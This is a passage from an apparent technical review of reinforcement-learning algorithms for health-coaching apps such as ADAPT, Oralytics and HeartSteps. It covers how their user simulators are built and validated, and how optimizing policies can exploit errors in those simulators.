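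The weekly score is the average of 12 questionnaire items, each rated from 1 to 7, such as whether exercise feels exhausting or energizing. The suggestions aim to change these feelings directly. According to the preparatory trial's description on TrialX, they are meant to trigger positive feelings and associate them with being active.

### The causal diagram

The design starts from the experts' causal diagram, in which two chains of arrows lead from a suggestion to the weekly score:

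- **Benefit:** A suggestion changes how many steps the patient takes in the next four hours and how pleasant she expects her next activity to be (her *anticipated affect*). Both influence the score at the end of the same week.
- **Burden:** A suggestion changes how much she browses the app in the next four hours, and whether she wears the wristband and completes the check-in the next morning. These influence how useful she finds the app the following week (its *perceived utility*). Perceived utility in turn influences her steps and anticipated affect, and through them the score at the end of that second week.

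The diagram also limits how much history the algorithm needs. In the diagram, earlier weeks affect later ones only through the weekly score and perceived utility, so the algorithm can discard most older details. This is a strong assumption, but an algorithm with one score a week could hardly learn from a much longer history.

### Missing answers as evidence of burden

The algorithm often has to estimate the weekly score because, from the third week on, the app randomly requests either all 12 survey items or a short version with three, and some patients will answer neither. The algorithm uses a *particle filter*, which keeps many guesses about the current score and gives more weight to those that fit the patient's recent steps, anticipated affect and any short survey answers. When a patient completes the full survey, the algorithm replaces the guesses with the actual score.

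Perceived utility is harder to observe, and Liu and colleagues treat missing answers as evidence of it. They assume that whether a patient completes the weekly survey depends on how useful she finds the app and, given that, not on her feelings towards exercise. If a patient skips the survey because she has begun to dread exercise, the assumption fails and the algorithm will overestimate her score.

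To estimate perceived utility during the trial, the algorithm uses a fixed formula:

E′ = 0.915 + 0.119·E + 0.318·V + 0.232·F + 0.905·C

E is last week's estimate, V is the standardized average number of page views, F is the share of days with the wristband on, and C is the share of days with a completed check-in. The researchers also included the weekly survey, but its estimated weight was zero because the daily signals already contained its information. Missing a weekly survey therefore does not change this estimate, while missing all of a week's daily check-ins lowers it by 0.9.

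Only 12 per cent of last week's estimate carries over directly. If a patient grows more annoyed over several months but still completes her daily check-ins, the formula will hardly reflect her annoyance.

### From 43 participants to 28 simulated users

The data came from a three-month micro-randomized trial. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *ADAPT Micro-Randomized Trial (ADAPT MRT)* lists a planned enrolment of 60 patients, and BiotechHunter's *ADAPT Micro-Randomized Trial* lists a start date of 20 May 2025. Of the 43 people who had completed the trial by 26 July 2026, Liu and colleagues excluded eight for missing data and seven for scores near the top of the scale.

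As in MiWaves, the exclusions for missing data probably removed some of the people the app burdened most. The simulator also doesn't model dropout, so its users can ignore the app but stay in the trial for all 36 weeks.

For steps, anticipated affect and the weekly score, the researchers fitted hierarchical models to all participants together. For perceived utility, they fitted a separate *state-space model* to each participant. One equation describes how this hidden state changes from week to week, and others relate it to page views, wristband use and survey answers. By a count of the published equations, the model has 57 coefficients per person, estimated from 11 weeks of data. Two of the 28 participants completed only one weekly survey in that time.

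With so little data, the designers' expectations affect the estimates considerably. They nudged the estimates towards positive effects of suggestions on steps and anticipated affect, negative effects on engagement, and a weaker response after many recent suggestions. The weekly averages of steps and anticipated affect had a correlation of about 0.9, so it is very hard to tell from the data alone which of them improves the score. To help the model separate the two, the designers started by assuming that anticipated affect has twice the weight of steps.

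To check the simulator, they ran each participant's recorded sequence of suggestions through it 100 times and counted how many of the real measurements fell within the middle 95 per cent of simulated values.

| Measurement | Share inside the range |
|---|---|
| Weekly score | 92.7% |
| Steps in the four hours after a decision | 89.9% |
| Anticipated affect | 93.8% |
| Page views, wristband use and daily check-ins (average) | 97.7% |

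These figures are close to the intended 95 per cent, but they come from the same data the researchers used to fit the models.

The planned trial lasts 36 weeks, three times as long as the preparatory one. To keep the simulated feelings from spiralling up or down over that time, Liu and colleagues required that any change in the score or in perceived utility shrink each week. A suggestion's effect on feelings therefore fades once the suggestions stop. This is a serious limitation for a trial about long-term maintenance, because the simulator cannot show which algorithm would leave patients with a lasting liking for exercise.

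### How the algorithm learns

All the learning versions use *randomized least-squares value iteration*. The method estimates the long-run value Q(s, a) of sending and of not sending as a weighted sum of 27 features, including the estimated score, perceived utility, recent steps and the number of recent suggestions. It works as follows:

1. In the first week, the app sends a suggestion at each decision point with a probability of 50 per cent.
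2. Every Monday night from the second week on, the algorithm sets a target value for each past decision. For the last decision of a week, the target is the weekly score plus γ times the estimated value of the next week's first decision. For every other decision, it is the estimated value of the decision that follows.
3. It finds the weights that best reproduce these targets by regression (the "least squares" in the name).
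4. It adds random noise to produce many versions of the weights, with more noise where data are scarce.
5. At each decision point, the share of versions in which sending has the higher value becomes the probability of sending, within the limits of 0.1 and 0.9.

The weekly score directly affects only the target for the last of the 12 decisions. If each decision had its own estimate, a score would need 12 weekly updates, a third of the trial, to influence the value of Monday morning's decision. Shared weights speed this up, but they make it harder to tell which suggestion helped.

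For each simulated user, the team calculated the starting estimates without that person's data, which avoids the overlap that made learning almost unnecessary in the Oralytics simulations. In the team's simulations, the algorithm also started with no preference between sending and not sending, so it had to learn one within 36 weeks.

### Reward shaping

The harm from a burdensome suggestion reaches the score a week later than the benefit. *Reward shaping* gives the algorithm an earlier signal by adding a term for the change in perceived utility:

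shaped reward = weekly score + γE′ − E

Suppose γ is 0.9 and perceived utility falls from 2 to 1.5 in one week and returns to 2 the next. The added term is 0.9 × 1.5 − 2 = −0.65 in the first week and 0.9 × 2 − 1.5 = 0.3 in the second. The discounted total is −0.65 + 0.9 × 0.3 = −0.38. For a user whose perceived utility stays at 2, the term is −0.2 in both weeks, and the discounted total is also −0.38.

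The totals match because each week's gain or loss cancels against the next. Shaping therefore doesn't change which policy is best in the long run, and it cannot make the algorithm optimize perceived utility for its own sake; it only makes the drop visible in the week it happens.

### Reward redistribution

Even a shaped reward is still a single number for 12 decisions. *Reward redistribution* divides it among them in two stages:

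1. The algorithm estimates what each decision contributed to the measurements along the two chains. It observes steps after every decision and isolates the part due to the suggestion. It observes anticipated affect, wristband use and check-ins only once a day, so it uses a regression to divide them between the morning and the afternoon decision.
2. A second regression predicts the weekly reward as the sum of 12 contributions based on these measurements. Each contribution then serves as the immediate reward of its decision.

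If step counts and anticipated affect tend to improve after morning suggestions, the algorithm gives those suggestions more of the credit and no longer has to wait for the score to propagate back through the week.

Unlike shaping, redistribution can change which policy looks best, because the 12 contributions only approximate the weekly reward. Redistribution also depends on the diagram. If a suggestion improves someone's feelings without affecting any of these measurements, the algorithm cannot credit the right decision.

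### The comparison

To test the algorithms under different conditions, Liu and colleagues measured how much a good policy could achieve. For each of the 28 participant models, they trained a reference policy on 5,000 simulated runs and compared its total score with that of never sending suggestions. They divided the gain by the standard deviation of the user's total score without suggestions. The average was 0.48 in the fitted simulator, 0.28 in a second environment with a stronger burden chain (which they label "≈ 0.2"), and 0.81 in a third with a stronger benefit chain.

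The real algorithm cannot be expected to match this reference because it gets one run per person instead of 5,000, does not receive the full score every week and has to keep choosing partly at random.

The researchers then ran their 200 simulated trials in each environment.

| Version | Total score over 36 weeks |
|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | Lower than with γ = 0.9 in all three environments |
| γ = 0.9 | No different from random sending |
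| γ = 0.9, with a separate estimate of each week's value | No better than without it, and slightly worse where effects are weak |
| γ = 0.9, with shaping | No different from random sending |
| γ = 0.9, with shaping and redistribution | Slightly better than random in two environments, clearly better with the stronger benefit chain |

The first two rows justify choosing γ = 0.9 for this algorithm, but the sending probabilities suggest that they are weak evidence for the benefit of planning months ahead. With γ = 0.9, the probability stayed close to 0.5 throughout, so the algorithm had learned almost nothing. Its higher score cannot have come from foresight, because it was sending suggestions almost at random. With γ = 0.5, the algorithm sent fewer suggestions, and its afternoon probability fell to about 0.42 in every environment. Liu and colleagues attribute its lower score to the short horizon.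 That may be part of the reason, but a short-sighted policy should send too many suggestions, because it undervalues the later burden.

The algorithm probably learned so little with γ = 0.9 because of noise. At that setting, the value of a decision includes the equivalent of about ten weekly scores, compared with two when γ = 0.5, and the noise in those scores can easily hide the effect of one suggestion.

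With redistribution, the policy did learn, though not much on average. In the fitted simulator and the one with stronger benefits, the morning probability rose to about 0.53 and the afternoon probability fell to about 0.47, which moves one suggestion from afternoon to morning every five or six weeks. The changes were larger for some users. For one simulated user, a morning suggestion improved anticipated affect almost seven times as much as an afternoon one, and the morning probability reached 0.71 by the end.

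Two features of the test favour redistribution. The simulator follows the same causal diagram that the algorithm uses to assign credit, so every effect of a suggestion passes through the measured variables. Redistribution also had its clearest win in the environment where the researchers had strengthened the effect of suggestions on steps and anticipated affect, which redistribution uses directly.

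The algorithm also learned when to send suggestions, but learned little about how many to send. Its overall rate stayed about the same, and in the environment with the stronger burden chain it barely distinguished between morning and afternoon. These results give no reason to expect it to send fewer suggestions to a patient who is being worn out by them.

Liu and colleagues chose the version with γ = 0.9, shaping and redistribution for the trial. This is a reasonable choice, since it did at least as well as the others in all three environments. They did not test redistribution without shaping, so the contribution of shaping is unknown. They also did not test a simpler alternative, a contextual bandit on the redistributed rewards. As of early October 2026, the team appeared not to have announced the start of the trial or any results.

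### How far ahead a policy values motivation

A policy values a user's motivation only as far ahead as its discount factor and the length of the simulated run allow. Suppose a suggestion raises motivation by one point, and a share a of that rise survives from each week to the next. Over a long run, the policy values the rise at

1 + γa + (γa)² + … = 1 / (1 − γa).

| Share that survives each week | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | All 36 weeks count equally |
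|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 |

If motivation fades quickly, the discount factor makes little difference. But if 95 per cent of a rise in motivation remains from one week to the next, discounting at γ = 0.5 leaves only about a ninth of the benefit over the trial, and even γ = 0.9 leaves less than half. The end of the run also excludes later benefits. With four weeks left, the same lasting rise is worth only 3.7 points even without discounting, so a policy gets less reward for building motivation just before the coaching ends, when the patient will need it most.

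Designers therefore need to know how long motivation lasts before they can judge which horizon is adequate. Liu and colleagues first assumed that about 40 per cent of a change in the weekly score carries over directly to the next week, then updated this estimate from the data. For all 21 participants with enough data, when a score was above the fitted model's prediction, the next score tended to be below its prediction. This may be because the models carry over too much of last week's score, which would exaggerate the lasting effect of a suggestion. Random error in the answers could also produce this pattern.

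A bandit can account for some later harms without planning. *BOTS* (Karine, Murphy and Marlin, 2024) adds a fixed bonus or penalty for each action to the bandit's estimate of the immediate reward. In the 50-day walking example, an ordinary bandit that knows the level of habituation reaches 1,900 steps. If it sends a message only when it expects the message to add more than 100 steps, it sends one on each of the first nine days and then every other day. The total rises to about 3,430 steps, slightly more than strict alternation achieves.

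The right penalty depends on the user's habituation and recovery, so it has to be learned from experience. Karine and colleagues tried several penalties at once on a group of simulated participants, fitted a statistical model of how the penalties affect the total reward, and used it to choose the penalties for the next group. Limited to 140 participants and only a few rounds, this method outperformed both an ordinary bandit and full reinforcement learning. The number of rounds matters because each takes 50 days, so 15 rounds with real people would take more than two years.

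But the penalty is the same in every state. It still applies on the last day, when a message can cause no later harm, and it cannot increase for a user who is close to leaving.

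## How well simulators predict real users

When the ADAPT team checked its simulator against real records, most of the measurements fell within the simulated ranges, but the team had built the simulator from those same records. A simulator that passes one test can still fail a harder one.

| Test, from weak to strong | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the data used for fitting | The equations can describe these people | New people, later weeks and other policies |
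| Predict people left out of the fitting | The simulated population resembles other participants in the same trial | Slow changes; people who left early |
| Predict weeks left out of the fitting | Trends continue as the model predicts while the coaching stays the same | The response to different coaching |
| Predict behaviour under a policy that did not generate the data | Causes and effects are about right for this change of policy | Larger changes; small differences between algorithms |
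| Rank policies in the order a later trial finds | The simulator was good enough for that choice | Choices between other policies |

Freigoun went no further than predicting held-out weeks for two Just Walk participants. A team choosing how often to send prompts needs more than that, because the new policy will usually send them at a different rate from the old one.

### Good coverage with the wrong effect

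A simulator's wide prediction ranges can contain most of the real data even if it is wrong about the effect of coaching. Suppose a user's steps in the four hours after a suggestion are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1,000, and the suggestion adds 100 steps. A correct simulator's 95 per cent range contains 95.0 per cent of the real counts. The range still contains 94.9 per cent if the simulator leaves out the suggestion's effect, and 94.5 per cent if it subtracts 100 steps instead of adding them. Detecting even this last difference would take about 7,600 suggestions, because almost all of the range comes from random variation.

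A better check uses the randomization in the source trial. The team measures how steps in the trial differed between times when a suggestion was sent and times when none was, then compares this difference with the one in the simulator. To test habituation, it can repeat the comparison separately for people who have recently received few messages and people who have received many.

The error for single predictions can instead make a simulator look worse than it is, because a simulator that reproduces random variation has to miss single sessions. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fitted a new Oralytics simulator to 72 participants after the trial. It reproduced the averages almost exactly, with no brushing in 47.3 per cent of windows compared with 47.7 per cent in the data. For single windows, the typical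 (root mean square) error was 78.5 seconds, which is large when people brush for about 131 seconds. But given how much each participant's brushing varied, two of the same person's windows picked at random would differ by about 88 seconds.

### A good fit and the wrong cause

A model can also predict behaviour well and be wrong about what causes it. Suppose half of a user's days are free and half are busy, and an app sends prompts on 70 per cent of the free days and 20 per cent of the busy ones. She walks 6,000 steps on free days and 4,000 on busy days, and the prompts have no effect. She then averages about 5,560 steps on days with a prompt and 4,550 on days without one. A model without data on which days are free estimates that each prompt adds about 1,000 steps, and its predictions remain accurate as long as the app keeps its policy. If the app starts sending a prompt every day, the model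 will predict an average of about 5,560 steps a day, but she will average 5,000.

A micro-randomized trial removes this error for messages because it randomizes when the app sends them, but it does not randomize motivation. If confident people walk more, confidence may lead to walking, walking may lead to confidence, or good health may lead to both. A simulator in which the policy raises activity by raising motivation depends on the effect of motivation on activity, which remains uncertain even if the source trial randomized every message.

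Two models of motivation can also agree perfectly during coaching and disagree once it ends. Suppose a user walks on 30 per cent of days without coaching, and coaching adds a gain g of up to 40 percentage points. Here are two ways the gain could change from day to day:

- **Quick fading:** g′ = 0.9g + 4 on a day with a prompt, and g′ = 0.9g on a day without one.
- **Slow fading:** g′ = g + 0.1(40 − g) on a day with a prompt, and g′ = 0.98g on a day without one.

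On days with a prompt the two equations are identical, since g + 0.1(40 − g) = 0.9g + 4.

| Chance of walking | Quick fading | Slow fading |
|---|---|---|
| After 30 days of daily prompts | 68% | 68% |
| After one further day without a prompt | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| After 30 further days without a prompt | 32% | 51% |
| With a prompt every fourth day, just after a prompt | 42% | 56% |

No amount of data from daily coaching can distinguish these models, and both would predict held-out people and held-out weeks equally well. After a single day without a prompt, their predictions differ by only three percentage points, yet they imply different policies. If the gain fades slowly, a prompt every fourth day preserves about two thirds of it, so the app can leave the user alone most days.

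### Simulators without the people who left

A simulator fitted only to people who completed a trial doesn't reflect how those who left early responded. Suppose 100 people start a programme with daily prompts. The prompts lead 60 of them to walk 400 more steps a day, and irritate the other 40 so much that they walk 700 fewer. Six of the 60 and 30 of the 40 leave early. Across everyone who started, daily prompts reduce walking by an average of 40 steps a day, but among the 64 completers they increase it by about 230, so tests on a simulator fitted to the completers would favour daily prompts.

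Testing the simulator on held-out participants does not reveal the problem if they also completed the trial. Simulating thousands of users does not help either, because they are all copies of the same 64 people. The completers also tolerated the earlier trial's policy, so their data provide little evidence about who would leave under a more demanding one.

ADAPT and MiWaves both excluded people with too many gaps in their records. The new Oralytics simulator handles gaps better because it counts a window without brushing as zero seconds, not as a missing value, so participants who gave up stay in the simulator as people who rarely brush. It leaves out seven of the 79 participants because an engineering fault corrupted their data, presumably regardless of how engaged they were.

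### Oralytics before and after the trial

Oralytics allows the most direct comparison between simulation and deployment. *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the last simulations before the trial. The team had replaced the ROBAS 2 data with data from ROBAS 3, in which 31 people used a better toothbrush sensor for 90 days, again without prompts. The outcome was seconds of brushing without too much pressure, capped at three minutes. The team again had to assume the effect of a prompt, so it simulated 12 variants, combining two effect sizes, three rates at which repeated prompts lose their effect, and brushing habits with or without a trend over time.

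| | Before the trial, across 12 variants | After the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Average brushing per window | 64.2 to 75.0 seconds | 68.8 seconds |
| Advantage of learning from all participants together over learning from each separately | 0.4 to 1.2 seconds | 0.35 seconds, in the new simulator |

The real average is within the predicted range, between the variants with a smaller effect of prompts (64.2 to 67.0 seconds) and those with a larger one (69.1 to 75.0). This doesn't show that the real effect also lies between them, because the average also depends on how much the trial participants would have brushed without prompts. The ROBAS 3 participants averaged 62.8 seconds without prompts. If the trial participants already brushed more than that, the prompts may have had no effect.

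The trial had no comparison group. According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), all 79 participants received the same programme. The algorithm randomized each prompt, so researchers can estimate a prompt's immediate effect, but Trella and colleagues leave that estimate to a separate primary analysis. Neither of their two papers compares the assumed effect of a prompt with a measured one.

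The result for pooling is a comparison between simulators, because no participant received the version that learns from each person separately. The ranking stayed the same when the data changed, which is some evidence for it, but the advantage shrank. The advantage was 4 to 6 seconds in the first simulations with ROBAS 2, although the team has since changed the outcome and the assumed effects. In the new simulator, the two versions were practically tied for participants in the bottom quarter, at about 43 seconds each.

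The new simulator also sets any negative immediate effect of a prompt to zero, because the team considered it nonsensical that a prompt could make someone brush less. This probably exaggerates the benefit of prompts, since the data for each person are sparse. Even if prompts had no effect, estimates for individuals would scatter around zero, and setting the negative ones to zero would leave a positive average. A policy trained in this simulator also could never learn that a prompt can annoy someone into skipping a session. Prompts can lower brushing only through the number sent recently, which the model includes as a separate influence.

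Some events in the trial had little to do with psychology. The service that ran the algorithm went down twice for two days, which left 23 participants the first time and 24 the second with an older schedule of prompts. The simulations before the trial had included a related problem. A phone fetches a new schedule only when its owner opens the app, so a participant who loses interest keeps receiving prompts based on old data, just when the policy should be adapting to the change.

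There is some evidence that predictions about when to send prompts hold up in practice. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, 2026) reports that adaptive timing of oral-health prompts achieved better coverage than fixed times based on what users said, and that preliminary results from an ongoing randomized trial agree with the earlier evaluations. However, brushing times are much easier to predict than how prompts change motivation, because ordinary records show when people brush.

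The next Oralytics trial should provide the missing comparison. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists 230 planned participants, a start in January 2026 and an end in September 2027. Everyone uses the toothbrush and an app that records brushing, but only one group receives coaching. The trial can therefore show the overall effect of coaching, but not which algorithm works best, because it doesn't assign people to different ones.

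### What the deployed algorithms learned

A simulator can also help researchers judge whether a deployed algorithm learned anything. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied the second HeartSteps trial, in which the algorithm learned separately for each of 91 people. They analysed the 63 people with enough usable decisions. For 18 of these, the algorithm's forecasts favoured the same choice at least 90 per cent of the time. That choice was to send suggestions for 17 people and not to send them for one.

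Such patterns can arise by chance, because the algorithm makes random choices and then learns from the results. To find out how often, Ghosh and colleagues fitted a model to each user, removed the effect of suggestions from it, and ran the algorithm in the altered simulator 500 times. About 20 per cent of these simulated trials produced a more extreme number of one-sided users than 18, so the total could easily be due to chance. The direction of the patterns is more informative, because none of the 500 trials produced as many as 17 users for whom sending seemed better, and all produced more than one for whom silence seemed better. For 13 of the 18 users, the individual pattern was also unlikely to be due to chance.

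The designers had expected the benefit of a suggestion to depend on where the person is, how much her recent step counts vary, and how much she uses the app. The first two expectations held up in the same kind of test. Only 4 of 43 users showed a consistent pattern for app use, fewer than chance would produce. App use was the variable for which the trial's simulator had no earlier data.

Trella and colleagues applied the same method to 16 situations in Oralytics. The algorithm had learned, for instance, that a prompt helps in the evening when someone has been brushing poorly, has received few prompts and did not open the app the day before. Its estimate of a prompt's benefit also rose over the trial for a similar morning situation in which the person had recently received more prompts, but simulations in which prompts had no effect produced the same rise.

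These analyses show that the algorithms found real differences, provided the simulators get the random variation right, but not that people walked or brushed more than they would have under a fixed policy. This limitation also matters for MiWaves, where reBandit's simulated advantage over random sending came mostly from the assumed habituation. To measure its real advantage, a trial would have to assign some participants to random sending.

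### Bloom: changed beliefs without a clear gain in activity

*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a field study that is a useful target for simulators that include motivation. For four weeks, 54 people used an app with weekly activity plans, reminders and a garden on the phone's lock screen that grew with their progress. A randomly chosen half also had Beebo, a language-model coach that talked with them, adjusted their plans and wrote their notifications.

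| | With Beebo | Without Beebo |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one's current activity is healthy (change on a 5-point scale) | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Enjoyment of activity (change on a 5-point scale) | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Confidence in one's ability to exercise (change) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Share reaching 150 minutes of activity a week | 31% → 74% | 41% → 71% |
| Daily time in the app, first and last day | 428 → 146 seconds | 126 → 12 seconds |

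Activity rose by 1,680 steps a day overall. The gain with Beebo was 692 steps smaller than without it, but the standard error was 432, so the difference could be due to chance. In interviews, people with Beebo described more changes in how they felt about exercise, including more enjoyment and less guilt about missed sessions. In the surveys, the difference in enjoyment was tiny, and Jörke and colleagues did not run significance tests. A simulator should therefore reproduce a moderate shift in beliefs with no clear advantage in measured activity.

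That rules out simple simulators in which better beliefs lead to more walking within days. In those, simulated users with Beebo should walk more than those without it during the study. A language-model client whose actions always follow its stated motivation would probably fail in the same way. The lack of change in confidence is also a problem for the models based on Social Cognitive Theory. Participants completed more than 80 per cent of their planned activity, which in the tank model should raise self-efficacy unless it is already near the top of the scale.

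At least two explanations remain. Plans and reminders, which both groups had, may drive activity in the first weeks, while beliefs take months to affect it. Or people may answer surveys more positively after four weeks with a friendly coach, without any change in what they do later. Activity declined more slowly with Beebo, by a difference of 229 daily steps per week, which would fit the first explanation, but this difference was not statistically significant either. A simulator could reproduce all the Bloom results with either mechanism, but a policy that values the coach for its long-term effect would be right only under the first.

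The increase of 1,680 steps is the difference between the study period and the months before it, and there was no group without an app. Participants also received between $126 and $250 and knew that researchers could see their activity. A simulator that attributes the whole increase to coaching would overestimate the effect of coaching.

### When a rough simulator is good enough

Gazi and colleagues argue that a simulator has to be "fit for purpose", a term they take from a US National Academies report on digital twins. A digital twin that controls an artificial pancreas has to be accurate for the individual patient because it sets the insulin dose. A simulator for a coaching app has to help a team choose an algorithm for the next trial, so it can be wrong about many things that do not affect that choice.

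The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let V(A) be the true value of policy A and e(A) the simulator's error for it. The simulated difference between two policies is

[V(A) + e(A)] − [V(B) + e(B)] = [V(A) − V(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)].

An error that is the same for both policies cancels out when they are compared. If the simulator overestimates everyone's daily walking by 2,000 steps, the ranking stays the same. The ranking can reverse only if the simulator's errors for the two policies differ by more than the policies' true values do.

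The objection is that a simulator's errors differ most between policies when it omits the mechanism that makes one policy better than another. In the 50-day StepCountJITAI example, sending a message every other day worked better than sending one daily because the user had time to recover from habituation. If the simulator omitted habituation, every correctly tailored message would add 200 steps, so daily messages would add 10,000 steps over the 50 days and alternate-day messages 5,000. The simulator would therefore rank the worse policy first, and simulating more users would make its estimates more precise without correcting the ranking.

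Both arguments are correct, but they apply to different decisions. A rough simulator is good enough for the choice in Oralytics between learning from everyone together (pooling) and learning from each person separately. That choice is mainly about how to handle noisy data. Errors about habituation should affect both versions similarly, and pooling had the higher average in all 12 variants.

The penalty that the Oralytics algorithm subtracts for sending a prompt affects how often people receive prompts. Trella and colleagues had set both parts of this penalty to 100 based on earlier simulations. In a pilot study with nine people, participants who had recently received more prompts brushed longer, which suggested that no penalty was necessary. The pilot also suggested that a prompt reduces brushing, which the team did not believe. They compromised on 80 and 40, values that still did well in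 the simulations. But the team had assumed how simulated users react to repeated prompts, so the simulations could not show whether these values suit real people.

A trial can test a ranking directly by assigning people to different algorithms, as Kumar and colleagues did in a 2024 study of engagement in mental health. Such trials are impractical when the differences are small. Participants' average brushing times in Oralytics have a standard deviation of roughly 40 seconds, so reliably detecting a one-second advantage would take about 25,000 people per group, while detecting a 10-second advantage would take about 250. The decisions that most need a real test, such as how often to send prompts, may also be the ones with differences large enough to detect.

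## How policies exploit what a simulator leaves out

Simulator errors matter more when an algorithm searches for the best policy than when researchers compare a handful of candidates. An algorithm that tries thousands of policies and keeps those with the highest simulated reward will favour policies that help users, but also policies whose reward the simulator overestimates. Gains from overestimated reward are called simulator exploitation, and they disappear once the policy coaches real people. The algorithm can't separate these gains from real improvements because both raise the simulated reward.

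### Why optimization selects for errors

As before, the simulated value of a policy is its real value V plus the simulator's error e. Let A be the policy with the highest simulated value and B the policy that would be best in reality. Since A won in the simulator, V(A) + e(A) is at least as large as V(B) + e(B), and therefore

e(A) − e(B) ≥ V(B) − V(A) ≥ 0.

A simulator overestimates the policy that scores highest in it by at least as much as it overestimates the policy that would work best with real users. This holds for any simulator and any kind of error.

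When a search compares more policies, the one it selects tends to have a larger simulator error. Suppose all candidate policies are equally good in reality, and the simulator's errors for them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 steps a day. On average, simulator error alone will make the top scorer among 10 candidates seem 77 steps a day better than the typical one. The advantage grows to 125 steps with 100 candidates and 193 steps with 10,000.

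Random errors of this kind make the chosen policy perform worse than the simulator predicted, but they don't cause harm. If the policies' real effects also vary with a standard deviation of 50 steps, on average half of the winner's apparent advantage is real, and a wider search still finds a better policy. The danger is greater when an action that raises the simulated reward also causes damage the simulator omits. The error is then largest for the policies that do the most damage, and the search moves towards them.

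### Sixty days of rewards

Suppose a user is active for 10 minutes a day without prompting. A reward adds 5 minutes that day, but it also multiplies the unprompted amount by 0.95 from the next day on. This is a simple form of the overjustification effect, and the numbers are invented. With daily rewards, the user's total after n days is

5n + 10 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹) = 5n + 200 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ).

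After 60 days of daily rewards, the user has been active for about 491 minutes, of which the rewards added 300 and about 191 were unprompted. Without rewards, the total would have been 600 minutes. A simulator that leaves out the decline in unprompted activity predicts 15 minutes a day with daily rewards, or 900 in total.

| Rewards over 60 days | Simulated minutes | True minutes | Simulator's error | Unprompted minutes a day afterwards |
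|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 600 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Every tenth day | 630 | 560 | 70 | 7.4 |
| Every fourth day | 675 | 504 | 171 | 4.6 |
| Every other day | 750 | 464 | 286 | 2.1 |
| Every day | 900 | 491 | 409 | 0.5 |

The simulator ranks these schedules in nearly the reverse of their true order. Each additional reward adds 5 simulated minutes, so any search for a higher simulated total ends at daily rewards, where the simulator's error is largest. In reality, daily rewards do slightly better than rewards every other day, but only because the user soon has little unprompted activity left to lose.

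A short test would not catch the mistake. Daily rewards increase activity at first, and by day 14 the user's total is 32 minutes higher than it would be without them. From day 15, she is active for less than 10 minutes a day, but her total stays ahead until day 32. A 30-day test would therefore find 307 minutes with rewards and 300 without, whether it used real people or a perfectly correct simulator. The test would also have to measure her activity after the rewards stop to show that her unprompted activity has fallen from 10 minutes a day to about 2.

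A simulator that includes the second effect can still lead to the wrong policy if the effect's size is wrong. Daily rewards reduce the 60-day total only if each one removes more than about 2.7 per cent of unprompted activity. A simulator that sets the loss at 2 per cent instead of the true 5 per cent predicts a total of about 651 minutes with daily rewards, which is still more than it predicts with none.

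Even in a correct simulator with 60-day runs, the best policy gives no rewards for 46 days and then one on each of the last 14. This produces 632 minutes of activity but leaves the user with 4.9 unprompted minutes a day. That outcome is undesirable, but the additional activity is real, so the policy is not exploiting the simulator. The fault is in the objective, which gives no value to anything after day 60.

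### Messages without a cost

Leaving out habituation leads to too many messages in the same way. A simulator fitted to the first few days of the first HeartSteps trial, with no habituation, would set the effect of every walking suggestion at more than four times the average over the six weeks. If the simulator also left out burden, its best policy would be to send a suggestion at all 210 decision points, about twice as many as participants received. Nobody in the trial experienced that rate of messages, so the trial data can't correct the simulator's predictions for it.

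StepCountJITAI includes habituation, but a policy can still exploit its rules for disengagement. In Karine and Marlin's equations, ten general messages in ten days reduce a disengagement risk of 0.8 to 0.28, while ten days of silence leave it at 0.8. A real person who is close to deleting an app would probably prefer the silence. In the simulator, however, a policy can risk sending tailored messages when it is unsure of the context, then send general ones so that it can make another mistake without the user disengaging.

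The policies that Karine and colleagues trained do not show this behaviour, because general messages add too few steps to make up for the habituation they cause. If a designer reused the equations but made general messages more effective, a policy would lose less by behaving this way.

Only a policy that plans ahead can exploit this omission. Disengagement risk doesn't affect the day's step count, so lowering it doesn't increase a contextual bandit's reward. Planning helps a policy when the simulated after-effects are right, but it also lets the policy exploit them when they are wrong. A bandit can exploit only errors in the immediate effect. That doesn't make it safe, since it would also choose daily rewards in the 60-day example, even in a correct simulator.

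### Users who are worth more after they leave

In StepCountJITAI, the policy receives a reward of zero for every remaining day after a user leaves. Step counts are never negative, so the policy gains nothing by driving someone away. It could gain by doing so if the reward can fall below zero, as it can when designers subtract a penalty for burden or low engagement.

Pulick and colleagues subtract such a daily penalty in a model where patients never drop out. Suppose a designer adds dropout to such a model and sets all rewards after dropout to zero. If a discouraged patient completes activities worth 0.1 a day and incurs a daily penalty of 0.3, the net reward is −0.2 a day. With 100 days left, keeping her in the programme yields −20, compared with 0 if she leaves. The policy can therefore earn more reward by annoying her until she leaves, although the designer introduced the penalty to protect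 patients like her.

A policy can also neglect people when the simulator underestimates how much they would benefit. In their simulation of a diabetes programme, Killian and colleagues assumed that contact lowers monthly dropout to 3 per cent at every age. Patients aged 30 to 44 drop out most without contact, so a contact seems to prevent almost twice as many departures among them as among patients aged 55 to 64. A policy that only maximizes the number of patients who stay next month will give the older group no contact if the younger group is large enough to use up the team's time.

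That priority depends on the assumed 3 per cent. If contact lowered the rate to 6 per cent for the younger patients and 1 per cent for the older ones, the older patients would benefit slightly more. The error can also persist, because a team that never contacts older patients collects no data on how they respond. The team can at least notice an overestimate, because the policy acts on it and the expected gains fail to appear.

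### Clients who reward pressure and flattery

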